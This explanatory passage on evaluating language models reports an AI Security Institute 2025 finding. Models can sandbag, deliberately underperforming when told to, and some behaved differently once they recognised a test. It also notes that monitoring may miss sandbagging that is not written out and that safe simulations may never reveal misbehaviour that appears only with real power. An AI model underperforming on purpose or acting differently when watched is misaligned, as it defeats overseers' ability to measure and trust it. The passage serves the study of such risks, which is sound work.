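A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute's 2025 report says that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. Its researchers searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted. In a few cases, however, models recognised the evaluation and acted differently. The researchers warn that their monitoring could miss sandbagging that a model does not write out in its reasoning.

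A fixed image classifier applies the same calculation to a picture whether or not an evaluator supplied it, so it poses no comparable problem. For language models, a worst-case search improves on an ordinary test by trying many settings and looking for those in which the model misbehaves. But it can only try settings that evaluators can create. If a model would act badly only with real power or access, a safe simulation might never reveal that behavior.
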